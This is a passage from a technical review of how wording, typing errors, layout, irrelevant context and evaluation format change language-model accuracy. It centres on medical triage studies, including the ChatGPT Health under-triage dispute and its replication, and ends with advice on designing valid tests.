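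The effect depended strongly on the task. Of the four tasks, answering yes/no questions about a passage is the closest to labelling a message. The four small models in the study lost between 5 and 12 percentage points on it, while the larger Llama-3.3-70B lost nothing in a sample of 100. Arithmetic suffered most, but part of that loss is not really a failure of the model, because swapping two digits turns 85 into 58 and a human reader would get the wrong number too. Swaps that affected a number made 77% of previously correct answers wrong, compared with 33% for swaps that affected only words. A service that depends on ages, doses or house numbers therefore needs another way to check them.

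Spoken input may be less of a problem. Adding filler words such as "um" had almost no effect, and neither did replacing words with others that sound the same, as speech recognition sometimes does. Real transcripts can also lose whole words, which these checks did not cover.

### Layout

The best-known result on layout comes from FormatSpread, a method Sclar and colleagues introduced in 2023. It varies separators, capital letters and spacing, and measures the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The largest gap among models of the time was 76 percentage points, according to Sadrieh, though typical gaps were smaller.

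Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tested an even smaller change. Prompts often include a few solved examples to show what kind of answer is wanted, and the researchers changed only the character separating these examples. They tried 30 characters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers many academic subjects. The gap between the best and worst character was 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?".

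GPT-4o's average over the 30 characters was 69%, with a standard deviation of 9 points, so the question mark was an extreme outlier. All these models are now old. A developer can avoid the problem by testing one layout and keeping it, but the risk returns when someone else controls the layout. For example, a hospital might update its record software and start sending patients' details to the triage service with a different separator.

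### Irrelevant or lengthy context

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models 400 mathematics problems of Olympiad difficulty. The models saw each problem alone, after a long passage of Shakespeare, or together with a second, unrelated problem:

| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | Two problems at once | Change in reasoning length after Shakespeare |
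|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 62.4% | −43% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 52.8% | −32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8% | 80.3% | 67.0% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 65.0% | −21% |

The models identified the Shakespeare text as irrelevant but still reasoned less. On easier problems, Qwen3-32B's reasoning up to its first candidate answer shrank by 12%, and its later reasoning, where it checks its work, shrank by 36%. Accuracy fell mainly on medium and hard problems.

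This affects speed as well as accuracy. If a developer tests a triage model on bare messages and then attaches each patient's record in live use, the model may reason for less time and make more mistakes than it did in the test. But the Olympiad problems took thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the effect may be quite different in size for a five-second decision. Irrelevant text shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 53%, but with reasoning off, it shortened the model's answers by only 19%.

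Irrelevant text also raised the models' stated confidence. The researchers showed Qwen3-32B the same unfinished solutions with and without irrelevant text and asked how confident it was. It gave the highest rating to 41% of the solutions without the text and to 85% with 16,000 tokens of it. A confidence cut-off that a developer chose using messages alone may therefore be wrong for messages with a record attached.

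### Whether rigid scoring exaggerates the effect

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A reworded prompt may lead a model to write out the correct option in words, and a scoring program that expects the letter B then marks it wrong. Another common method compares the probabilities the model assigns to the answer options instead of scoring its written reply.

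The researchers ran seven models on six tests with 12 versions of the prompt. They scored the answers by the usual automatic methods and also with a second language model that judged whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On a set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under automatic scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On a mathematics test, where the automatic method could recognise equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little between prompts under either method.

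People then checked the answers to 300 of the questions. For 27% of these questions, and 48% on the hardest test, the model was right with some of the 12 prompts and wrong with others. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so chance explains little of this. Average accuracy hardly changed because a new prompt made the model get some questions wrong but about as many others right. Better scoring therefore removes most of the change in average accuracy but leaves many changes in individual cases, which is also where Sadrieh found most of the variation.

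This objection doesn't apply to the loss from irrelevant context, because a language model judged the Olympiad answers by their meaning. The evidence on typing errors is less certain, since the scoring program for arithmetic looked for the answer in a fixed place. However, Zhu and colleagues also found that typing errors in the sentences needed to solve a problem lowered scores by 21 points, while errors in irrelevant sentences lowered them by 2.5. If the errors had only changed the form of the answer, the two drops should have been similar, though the needed sentences also contain the numbers. The layout results are the most doubtful, because an odd separator can easily change the form of a reply. Hua and colleagues also found that automatic scoring exaggerated the sensitivity of two of the small models that Su and colleagues tested.

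This objection matters less for a live service, because strict scoring catches correct answers that the software cannot use. A test should record whether the answer was right and whether the software could use it. The two failures need different fixes, and the developer can fix unusable answers by changing the software or restricting the output format. The next section describes a dispute about ChatGPT Health in which the form of the test changed the result.

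### Consistency on easy questions

Average accuracy can be very high while some questions still get inconsistent answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 groups of four, and those in a group test the same skill at the same difficulty but differ in names, clause order or the picture. The researchers sampled six answers per question from each of 18 models.

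The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. These five models averaged 86%. If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, all 16 would be right only 61% of the time. The models' mistakes must therefore be concentrated in a minority of groups, and a developer who found those groups would know which kinds of case to send to a person.

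Rigid scoring cannot explain the result, because a language model graded the answers, and a second model that checked those marked wrong flagged only 3% as possibly correct. But the drop to 86% reflects more than sensitivity to wording. It includes run-to-run variation, which a later section covers, and some of the changes within a group also change the correct answer. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so failures are more common than they would be on ordinary requests. Of the wrong answers, 73% involved reading a picture, which a text-only service would not need to do.

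Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions correctly even after the researchers had removed those that fewer than three of four volunteers could solve. Each volunteer saw only one version of a question, once, so there is no human figure comparable to the 86%.

### How patients phrase their questions

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether a treatment works and whether it does *not* work, a change in wording that patients often make without noticing. Each model received the same summaries of clinical trials each time, so its conclusion about the evidence should not have changed.

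The two answers reached the same conclusion in 72.0% of pairs. When the researchers asked the positive question twice in identical words, the answers agreed in 76.2% of pairs. The phrasing had an effect, but most of the disagreement occurred even without a change in wording. Without the identical repeats, all of the disagreement would have seemed to come from the phrasing. The effect was larger in conversations where the patient kept pressing the same view, where agreement fell from 78.4% to 70.7%. Whether the question used plain or technical terms made no detectable difference.

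The study counted disagreements but did not record which way the answers moved, which a triage service would need to know. If adding "it's probably nothing, is it?" makes the model more likely to answer "routine", it will be more likely to miss urgent cases among patients who play down their symptoms.

### Models compared with medical students

Yun and colleagues had no clinicians for comparison, but Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, gave the same 800 medical texts to four models and 36 medical students. The models, all now old, were GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. The models and students judged whether the patient could manage at home, should come in, or needed a test or referral. Some texts had the patient's gender swapped or removed. Others had hesitant phrases or exclamations added, or were rewritten as a conversation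 or a summary.

The researchers conclude that changes of gender and style affected the models more than the students. Their evidence is mutual information, which measures how much the decision on the original text reveals about the decision on the changed one. It is low for anyone who gives the same answer in nearly every case, even if changing the text never changes their decisions. For example, a model that recommends home care in 2% of cases, and makes the same decisions after the text is changed, scores 0.14 bits. A student who recommends home care in half of the cases, and changes one decision in ten, scores 0.53 bits. The models in the study almost never recommended home care and almost always recommended tests or referrals, so they would have scored low on those questions even if they were perfectly stable. The researchers' conclusion may still be right, but mutual information doesn't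 establish it.

"I think my chest might be sort of tight" is weaker evidence of a heart attack than "my chest is tight", so a model that responds to them differently isn't necessarily making a mistake.

Conversations and summaries written by GPT-4 changed the students' answers more than the models' answers, though a model that nearly always gives the same answer has little room to change. With summaries, students recommended home care over 30% more often and tests or referrals about 20% less often. The summaries may have left out details that made a case look serious. In the triage service, a clinician who receives an alert should therefore see the patient's own message, not only a model's summary of it.

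### When a more detailed prompt changes the kind of error

Developers often respond to wrong answers by adding instructions to the prompt. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tried this with an invented law about who may join a spacecraft's crew. Under the law, an exemption can excuse an applicant from a requirement, but a further rule can cancel the exemption. With a general prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly refused 7 of 68 applicants and wrongly approved none. The researchers then told the model to consider each exemption separately and warned it about chains of exceptions.

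| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Wrongly refused | Wrongly approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General prompt | 7 | 0 | 90% |
| More detailed prompt | 4 | 20 | 65% |

The added advice was correct and reduced the errors it was meant to prevent. But the model also began to grant exemptions where none applied, and approved applicants with 499 flight hours when the law required 500. GPT-5.4 hardly changed, going from no errors to one wrongful refusal.

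For these 68 applicants, the detailed prompt led to 20 more wrongful approvals and 3 fewer wrongful refusals, so it would be an improvement only if a wrongful refusal were at least seven times as bad as a wrongful approval. The accuracy figure does not show this trade-off. The result comes from a single alternative prompt, and the researchers sell a rival system that applies rules with ordinary software. The exact numbers are also out of date, because a month later Opus 4.6 got 67 of the 68 cases right with the general prompt. Still, the experiment shows that changing a prompt can reduce one kind of error while increasing another.

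### What causes sensitivity

The best-supported explanation concerns typing errors, which break a word up into unusual tokens. According to Zhu and colleagues, the model then misreads the word, and the fragments draw its attention away from the rest of the text. When they restored the correct tokens, accuracy returned to normal. When they corrected only the attention, three of the four models did even worse, because the models now attended to the right place but still misread the word.

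For paraphrases, Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, propose a more general explanation. Inside the model, a prompt becomes a long list of numbers, h, which each layer of the model transforms. If two prompts have the same meaning, their lists might be expected to become more alike from layer to layer. Instead they moved apart in the models that Liu and Chu tested. For small differences, this gives an approximate limit on how far the answer can shift:

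|Δ log p| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

Here p is the probability of the correct next token, Δh is the difference between the two prompts' lists, and g measures how strongly log p responds to changes in h. In Llama 3.2 3B, ‖Δh‖ grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Some of this growth may only mean that the numbers are larger in later layers. But sensitivity fell when Liu and Chu set the difference to zero at one layer, which suggests that the difference helps cause it. The largest model they tested had only 4 billion parameters.

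The formula gives a limit on how much an answer could change but doesn't predict whether it will, so it cannot identify the messages that a model will get wrong. Zhu and colleagues' measure of diverted attention has the same weakness, because it no longer predicted which answers would become wrong once they accounted for whether an error was in a number. Rodionov and colleagues describe how irrelevant text reduces checking but don't explain what happens inside the model.

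These studies help a developer decide which messages to test. Typing errors are most dangerous in facts that appear only once and that nothing else in the message implies, such as a dose. Irrelevant context is most dangerous in difficult cases. Developers can find out which of these messages fail only by testing them.

### What reduces sensitivity, and at what cost

Correcting the input worked poorly in tests by Zhu and colleagues. With Llama-3.1-8B, a spell-checker recovered 30% of the accuracy lost to neighbouring-key errors on reading questions and 13% on arithmetic. It lowered accuracy on both when characters were swapped, because it replaced some damaged words with the wrong real ones. Asking the model to repair the text first was much riskier. It recovered half of the loss on arithmetic with neighbouring-key errors, but accuracy on the reading questions fell from 73% to 13%, because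 the model rewrote the passage that the question was about. This repair step also needs an extra request, which adds latency.

Detecting damaged words works better than repairing them. The researchers' own detector was fairly accurate, but its repairs restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time. The triage service could use such a detector to send badly damaged messages to the nurses' queue. This would take up nurses' time, and the detector would still miss a wrong number that looks normal.

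Fixed forms avoid some of these problems, though none of these studies tested them. A form can ask for the patient's age in its own field and reject an entry of 580. It also gives the model the same layout every time, and ordinary software can apply rules to the fields. But a form takes time to fill in, a frightened person may give up halfway, and there may be no field for an important fact. The nurse-guideline system described earlier, which answered a fixed list of questions about each case, was much less accurate on outside cases that gave less detail. A short form with room for free text is a reasonable compromise, but the model still has to read the free text.

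Developers can easily fix their own part of the prompt. When Su and colleagues stated in the prompt which character separated the examples, Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU rose by 14 points. Developers can also easily leave out irrelevant records, but some messages, such as the earlier one about "that thing again", make sense only with the patient's record.

In Sadrieh's comparison, training on a mix of prompt wordings raised average accuracy the most, but it did not reliably make results on individual examples more stable. For 57% of the model's parameters, at least two wordings pushed the value in opposite directions during training. Two new methods that resolve these conflicts nearly halved the variation on individual examples with little loss of accuracy, but only when all of the model's parameters were being trained. That takes a lot of computing and is impossible for customers who cannot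 change a commercial model's parameters.

Training models to handle irrelevant context was less successful. Rodionov and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems surrounded by unrelated text. After training, its reasoning was almost as long as normal, but 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation still cut its accuracy from 96.1% to 89.8%.

A developer who cannot retrain the model can send each message several times, with the instructions worded differently each time, and combine the answers. If the answers conflict, the message can go to a nurse. The requests can run at the same time, so the added delay may be small, but using three wordings triples the cost and the server load, and the extra load can make answers late.

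### How to run the test

1. Collect real phrasings. Take them from the service's own records, and include different groups of users, devices and ways of getting in touch.
2. Generate more versions and check them. A language model can write paraphrases quickly, but people who know the task should confirm that each one keeps every fact and the same correct answer. They should look especially at numbers, negatives and words such as "maybe". This step removes a lot of material: Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 of 251 groups of questions after checking them for ambiguity, faulty variants and wrong answers.
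3. Change one thing at a time. Otherwise nobody will know whether the typing errors or the attached record caused a failure. Send the unchanged message several times as well, as Yun and colleagues did, to separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation. Afterwards, try a few combinations that occur together in practice, such as typing errors in a message with a long record.
4. Report more than the mean. Give the result for the worst version, the share of cases that the model gets right in every version, and the number of versions. The last figure matters because the worst of 30 versions will usually look worse than the worst of five. Count misses and false alarms separately for each version.

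The direction of error can matter more than the number of errors. Suppose the triage service runs a day's 10,000 messages in three versions. A miss costs 100, a false alarm costs 1, and staff can read every alert:

| Version | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the patients sent them | 10 | 980 | 90.1% | 1,980 |
| With typing errors added | 30 | 960 | 90.1% | 3,960 |
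| With the patient's record attached | 4 | 986 | 90.1% | 1,386 |

The typing errors double the daily cost, because 20 more emergencies go to the ordinary inbox. Readers of a report that gave only accuracy would conclude that neither change had any effect.

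## Emergency triage: how the form of the test changes the result

Besides the patient's words, a test sets which answers the model may give, whether it can ask a question, and how much information it has when it must decide. These choices matter a great deal in medical triage, where studies of similar emergencies have reported very different error rates. A prominent dispute is about ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026.

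### The ChatGPT Health study

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) used 30 medical situations, each written in two forms, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood tests. Each of the 60 cases had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. This gave 960 answers.

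The prompt allowed four recommendations: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. ChatGPT Health had to choose one letter from A to D using only the information in the message, even if it would normally have asked a question first. Three physicians had set the correct level from clinical guidelines. For half of the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. These are the results for the other half, where only one level was correct:

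| Correct level | Answers | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | 65% | – |
| Doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 1% | 6% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 22% | 1% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48% | – | 52% |

The product did worst on the least and most urgent cases. Its errors on non-urgent cases were fairly mild, since it usually recommended a routine appointment and never the emergency department. But in about half of its answers on emergencies, it told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Only 9% of all 480 answers in the table understated the urgency, because few of the cases were emergencies.

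In borderline cases, where two triage levels were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of answers with reassurance from friends or family and 3.3% without it. The reassurance made the answers less stable but not clearly less cautious, since only 21 of the 40 shifts across both groups were towards less urgent care.

The product was also inconsistent in showing suicidal patients a banner with a crisis line. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message gave only symptoms, and in none of the 16 when it also included normal laboratory results. For a patient whose antidepressant had failed, the banner appeared in 7 answers without laboratory results and 16 with them. In 10 of the 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts, it never appeared.

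### Two conditions behind the 52%

The 64 answers about emergencies came from only four cases, which covered a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that can affect people with diabetes). The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 answers that were not urgent enough.

The 52% therefore depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers chose. Without asthma, the rate would have been 5 of 32, or 16%. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, such as stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right. Adding these to the original four cases gives 33 of 192, or 17%. (The textbook cases ran more than two weeks after the others, so OpenAI may have changed the model in between.)

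The 16 versions add less evidence than 16 different cases would. In the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026), one reviewer pointed out that the variations hardly affected the overall results, so the study had not really tested the product 960 times. Repeating an asthma case with a patient of a different race shows whether race affects the result, but not whether the product recognises other emergencies.

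The product's explanations still suggest that it sometimes underrates an emergency when an obvious sign is missing, even though the patient's decline is already reason enough to act. In the asthma case with measurements, ChatGPT Health mentioned that raised carbon dioxide was an early warning sign, then judged the situation less serious because the patient could still speak in full sentences. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The chatbots rated only 5.5% of 415 psychiatric emergency trials too low, with an uncertainty range of 1.8% to 15.9%. In those trials, they had often identified that the patient was getting much worse but chose a lower level because there was no active suicidal intent or other classic sign.

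OpenAI objected that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, according to the medical news site Pulse Today. A reviewer had raised a similar point before publication and suggested letting the model answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that single-letter answers were easier to score reproducibly, and said they had not tried other prompts. They also argued that real patients' messages would be less complete than the study's cases, so the product would probably do no better in actual use.

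### The same cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested this by giving the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the plainest of the 16 versions, with no reassurance and no barrier to care, and ran it in four formats:

- the original prompt, unchanged
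- the original wording without the instructions on how to answer, so that the model replied in free text
- a rewrite in a patient's voice with the same facts, also answered in free text
- the same rewrite, answered with a single letter

A physician compared the rewrites with the originals, and the researchers replaced eight rewrites that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. Two language models then converted each free-text answer into a letter based on its main recommendation, ignoring advice about what to do if the situation changed.

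The table shows how often the answers on the four emergency cases were not urgent enough. The ChatGPT Health column comes from the original study and covers all 16 versions.

| Case | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, original wording, free text | Six models, patient's wording, free text | Six models, patient's wording, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
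| Asthma, with measurements | 81% | 0% | 8% | 38% | 0% |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 94% | 67% | 83% | 100% | 83% |
| Ketoacidosis, with blood tests | 31% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0% | 0% | 50% | 63% | 0% |
| All four cases | 52% | 17% | 35% | 50% | 21% |

With the patient's wording, the rate was 50% when the models answered in free text and 21% when they answered with a single letter, although they had received the same facts. This difference was barely visible in the accuracy over all 60 cases, which stayed between 78.7% and 84.4% in every format.

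The free-text answers were less alarming than the 50% figure implies. Every answer counted as an error was only one level less urgent than the correct one. On the two symptoms-only cases, the advice was typically to be seen the same day, but the scale has no level between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now". For ketoacidosis, a typical answer was to check blood sugar and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or if the patient couldn't check them. This counted as an error, even though a patient without a meter who followed the advice would go straight to the emergency department.

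Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the decision to seek more urgent care depend on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question. In real use the patient could reply, but the test ended after one answer, so it scored the first step of a conversation as if it were the final decision.

### Why the replication's two experiments disagreed

An earlier experiment by the same researchers had favoured free text. They wrote 17 cases of their own with the help of language models and tested five models. Accuracy was 63.6% with exam-style instructions and 70.1% when the models replied freely to patient-style messages. The difference was most dramatic for one asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format:

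| Model | Chose emergency care when forced to give a letter | Recommended emergency care in free text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Requiring a letter lowered the models' accuracy on patient-style messages in the first experiment but raised it in the later one. Fraile Navarro and colleagues give three reasons for the reversal. First, the cases were different, and some of the patient-style messages in the first experiment left out measurements. Second, the first experiment changed the general instructions and the answer format together, so it could not separate their effects. Third, scoring free text depends on how clear the advice is. "Be seen today, and go to the emergency department if your ketones are high"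 is harder to convert into a letter than "Go to the emergency department."

The researchers have therefore dropped their earlier claim that natural conversation improves triage. A developer cannot assume either format is safer, because the effect of the format depends on the case and the model.

### What the replication leaves open

One physician on the research team reviewed 24 answers, chosen to include many difficult ones. In each of 15 disputed cases, the physician's reading of the model's recommendation matched that of at least one of the two language models that had scored it. But the physician's own view of the right care fell within the study's accepted levels in only 6 of the 15. Two of the 24 answers were about the symptoms-only emergencies, and the physician considered "within 24 to 48 hours" safe and appropriate in both cases.

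One physician's opinion is not enough to overturn the urgency levels that three others set from published guidelines. But the asthma case accounts for most of the original study's emergency errors, so if physicians disagree about how urgent it is, much of the 52% error rate may reflect that disagreement. A larger panel of physicians who did not know the models' answers could settle whether they do.

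The replication also cannot show that the format caused ChatGPT Health's errors. The product was not available in the researchers' region, so they tested other models. With the original prompt, their under-triage rate was only 17%, so something other than the format must explain why the product did worse. According to the original study's supplement, the product ran on GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than most of those in the replication. The wording of the 16 versions may also have contributed, since ChatGPT Health under-triaged only one of the four emergencies in the version the replication used.

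The 50% in free text is close to the original 52%, but the errors were different. ChatGPT Health failed on ketoacidosis only when the message included blood tests, whereas the six models always got that version right and failed on the one without blood tests. The format can produce a rate of about 50%, but that does not mean it produced the original 52%.

The models also wrote a new answer for each format, so asking for a letter may have changed what they recommended as well as how the researchers scored it. To separate these effects, the researchers could have asked each model to choose the letter that matched its own written advice.

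None of these tests involved patients. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* summarises a study in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but much less accurate advice when real people supplied the information. Some users left out details or misunderstood the first reply. The model sometimes focused on a single term or responded differently to similar symptoms. A model's score on complete, written cases may therefore be a poor predictor of what happens when a worried person uses it.

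### When the evidence arrives in stages

A triage nurse also starts with only the main problem the patient names, and learns the rest through questions and measurements. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on triage conversations. Language models generated 425 of the conversations from real emergency department records, and two emergency clinicians wrote another 50. The six models being tested rated urgency on the five-level scale that most US emergency departments use.

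Each model gave a rating at five points, first after the opening four turns, which cover the main complaint, and then after 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining conversation. For comparison, it also rated the complete written record. The score, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement with the correct levels and 0 for agreement no better than chance. An error of two levels counts four times as much as an error of one. These are the scores on the 425 generated conversations:

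| Model | Complete record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

No model clearly improved after the first four turns, and the two Qwen models got clearly worse. Scores were higher on the clinicians' conversations, but the later turns again brought no clear gain. Turning reasoning on usually didn't help.

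Deleting the opening of the conversation changed the scores, but deleting later parts made almost no difference. When the researchers moved the opening to the end, scores on the whole conversation returned to about normal. The models therefore seem to rely on the main complaint wherever it appears, rather than just on whatever comes first.

The models could find important facts in the later turns. Claude and GPT agreed on an average of 3.8 warning signs per conversation in the most urgent cases and 1.8 in the least urgent. Yet for the four open models, the probability they gave the correct level typically fell by a factor of two to six over the conversation. Since their scores stayed flat or fell, these models were becoming more confident in wrong answers.

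In another experiment, the models could choose at each point to give a rating or wait for more of the conversation. Most gave a rating after a quarter or half of the remaining turns. Three clinicians who read the same 50 conversations usually waited longer and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30. The clinicians were co-authors of the study, but their high scores show that the conversations contained enough information to reach the right rating.

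Tests on completed records don't show whether a model will revise its rating when an important fact appears in the fifteenth turn of a conversation. A nurse has already chosen the questions, left out irrelevant remarks and put each finding in a labelled field, so a good result shows only that the model can rate a finished summary.

At every point in the conversation, every model also made the dangerous error of rating some of the most urgent cases too low. Most ratings fell on the second and third of the five levels. The models agreed with each other more than with the correct answers, so a vote among them would not solve the problem. The test used text conversations with no deadline and about equal numbers of cases at each level, so its scores do not predict error rates in a real department.

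### Having the model carry out a nursing guideline

Telephone nurses already have a way to make sure they use the relevant facts, which is a guideline with a fixed list of questions. ALLMTS, the guided system described earlier, has a language model follow the same procedure:

1. The model extracts the patient's age, sex and main complaint from the nurse's written note.
2. The system searches 314 guidelines for likely matches, and the model chooses one.
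3. The model answers every question in that guideline with yes or no.
4. Ordinary software reads the answers from the most urgent level to the least, and the first "yes" determines the recommendation.

A nurse can therefore trace each recommendation to one question. Janiszewski and colleagues compared the system with simpler uses of the same model, GPT-5.2, on their 566 cases:

| Method | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
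|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |
| Model with web search | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Model with the guideline's text in the prompt | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| ALLMTS | 95% | 2% | 4% |

Most of the improvement came from giving the model the right guideline. Going through the questions one by one added another five percentage points. In 9 of the 566 cases, ALLMTS didn't answer "yes" to any question and gave no recommendation. The researchers counted these as not urgent enough, but a live service could send them to a nurse.

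The scale affected the results here too. The model alone had to choose from the guidelines' full list of recommendations, some of which differ only slightly. When it chose from five broad levels of urgency instead, the share of answers that were too urgent fell from 44% to 25%, and accuracy rose from 47% to 67%. Over-triage rates from studies with different scales are therefore not directly comparable.

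On 50 of the cases, ALLMTS was right 98% of the time and a panel of five expert nurses was right 94.4% of the time. This comparison favours the system because its developers built it around the guidelines that the cases were written to test. The developers are also a software partner of the company that owns the guidelines.

The low accuracy on outside cases, 41% and 58%, is probably due largely to how the system handles missing information. It answers "no" to any question the note does not cover. This can work for a detailed note by a nurse, who would normally record important symptoms, but it is risky for a patient's own message. In the earlier message about "that thing again", the patient never mentions chest pain, so the system would record that there was none.

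In the first outside set, more than half of the errors were cases without a recommendation. In the second, most were confident recommendations at the wrong level, which are more dangerous because they would not trigger a fallback. Clinicians judged that many of these cases needed a further question. The developers are working on a version that can record an answer as unknown, then ask the caller or pass the case to a nurse.

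### Tests in emergency dispatch

Emergency dispatchers also have to rate incomplete accounts. Guey and colleagues tested whether irrelevant details about people affect how language models rate police calls. They wrote two versions of each of 15 calls, differing only in one such detail: signs that someone was Muslim, the sex of a person involved, or a description of the suspect as a Black man. Eleven models rated each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin Chinese, for a total of 19,800 answers.

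In six calls about violence in progress, the detail changed the rating by an average of 0.015 levels on the five-level scale. In the other nine, such as calls about loitering or an abandoned bag, it changed the rating by an average of 0.207 levels. Human dispatchers also find such calls harder. Guey and colleagues cite an analysis by Simpson and Orosco of 515,155 police calls, in which dispatchers correctly classified 93% of calls about events in progress and 83% of the others.

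The direction of the change depended on the call. In English, signs that a man was Muslim raised the rating by 0.385 levels when he left a bag at a subway station but lowered it by 0.233 when he stood near a monument. A few models caused most of the drop. Averaging the two results would make the bias look small.

The effects of sex and race also depended on the language. Changing a person's sex had about twice as much effect in Mandarin as in English (0.154 levels against 0.079), while mentioning race had about twice as much effect in English as in Mandarin (0.109 against 0.055). A call centre that serves speakers of several languages therefore has to test the model in each language.

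Comparing two versions of a call can show that a model is inconsistent, but not which rating is right. Guey and colleagues describe one of their calls, about a workplace hostage situation, as ECHO, the highest level. Yet they report that every model rated the calls about violence in progress DELTA, one level lower. Judged only by the difference between versions, the models made no errors on this call, even though both ratings may have been too low.

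The model received each of these calls as a written transcript, all at once. Li and colleagues came closer to a real call by simulating both a caller and a dispatcher. The callers included bystanders, relatives and people who spoke little of the dispatcher's language. In the calls that physicians judged, the dispatcher gave advice 91% of the time and call-back instructions 97% of the time.

But a simulated caller may be easier to help than a real one. Both models drew on the same medical reference material, and only five real emergency calls served as examples of how callers speak. The researchers propose the system mainly for training dispatchers and testing protocols. Neither this study nor the police study shows how often a language model would misjudge live calls.

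### What a valid test needs

The test should use the output format of the live system. If software acts on a one-word answer, the test should require one. If patients read the model's advice, people should judge what a patient who followed it would do, including any conditional instructions. If language models score the answers, the developer should report how often they disagree and have clinicians check a sample. The scale also has to match the available actions. In the message-triage example, the only labels are "emergency" and "routine", so the service has to decide in advance what happens to a patient who should be seen the same day.

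The test should give the model information in the order the live system would receive it, and should answer the model's questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing these answers in advance instead of having another model improvise them, so that every model under test gets the same facts. A script can include a standard reply, such as "I don't know", for questions that nobody foresaw.

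Scripted answers let a developer test directly whether a model uses late evidence. Suppose the message-triage service receives the earlier message, "its doing that thing again like in march only worse. arm too. do i still come in thurs", and may ask one question. The developer writes two versions of the case that differ only in the patient's reply about March. In one, the patient says, "tight chest, they kept me in for my heart". In the other, the patient says the problem in March was a pulled shoulder muscle.

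| Point in the case | Heart version | Shoulder version |
|---|---|---|
| First message | Ask or alert a clinician | Ask or alert a clinician |
| After the reply about March | Alert a clinician | Ordinary inbox |
| No reply in the time allowed | Alert a clinician | Alert a clinician |

Clinicians would have to confirm these actions. A model that ignores the reply gives both versions the same label, so it cannot get both right. The test should also time the exchange from the first message, because the patient with heart trouble is waiting throughout.

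The developer should count misses and false alarms separately for each condition. Combining all conditions would hide a weakness in one of them, such as ChatGPT Health's weakness with asthma, and combining misses with false alarms would hide the change from 17% to 50% in the replication. The developer should also report how many different emergencies the test contains, since 16 versions of one asthma attack test only one emergency.

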